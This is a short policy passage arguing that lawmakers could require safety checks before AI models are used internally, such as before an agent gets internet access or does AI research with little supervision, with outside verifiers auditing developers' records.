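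Checks before internal use would address several of the incidents of 2026 more directly than any release test. A legislature could require a check at specific points, such as before an agent first gets access to the internet or before a company lets a model do AI research with little supervision. It could not sensibly require approval for every training run, because developers constantly change and try out their models. Developers could carry out most of the required checks themselves, with outside verifiers inspecting the records and repeating a sample.
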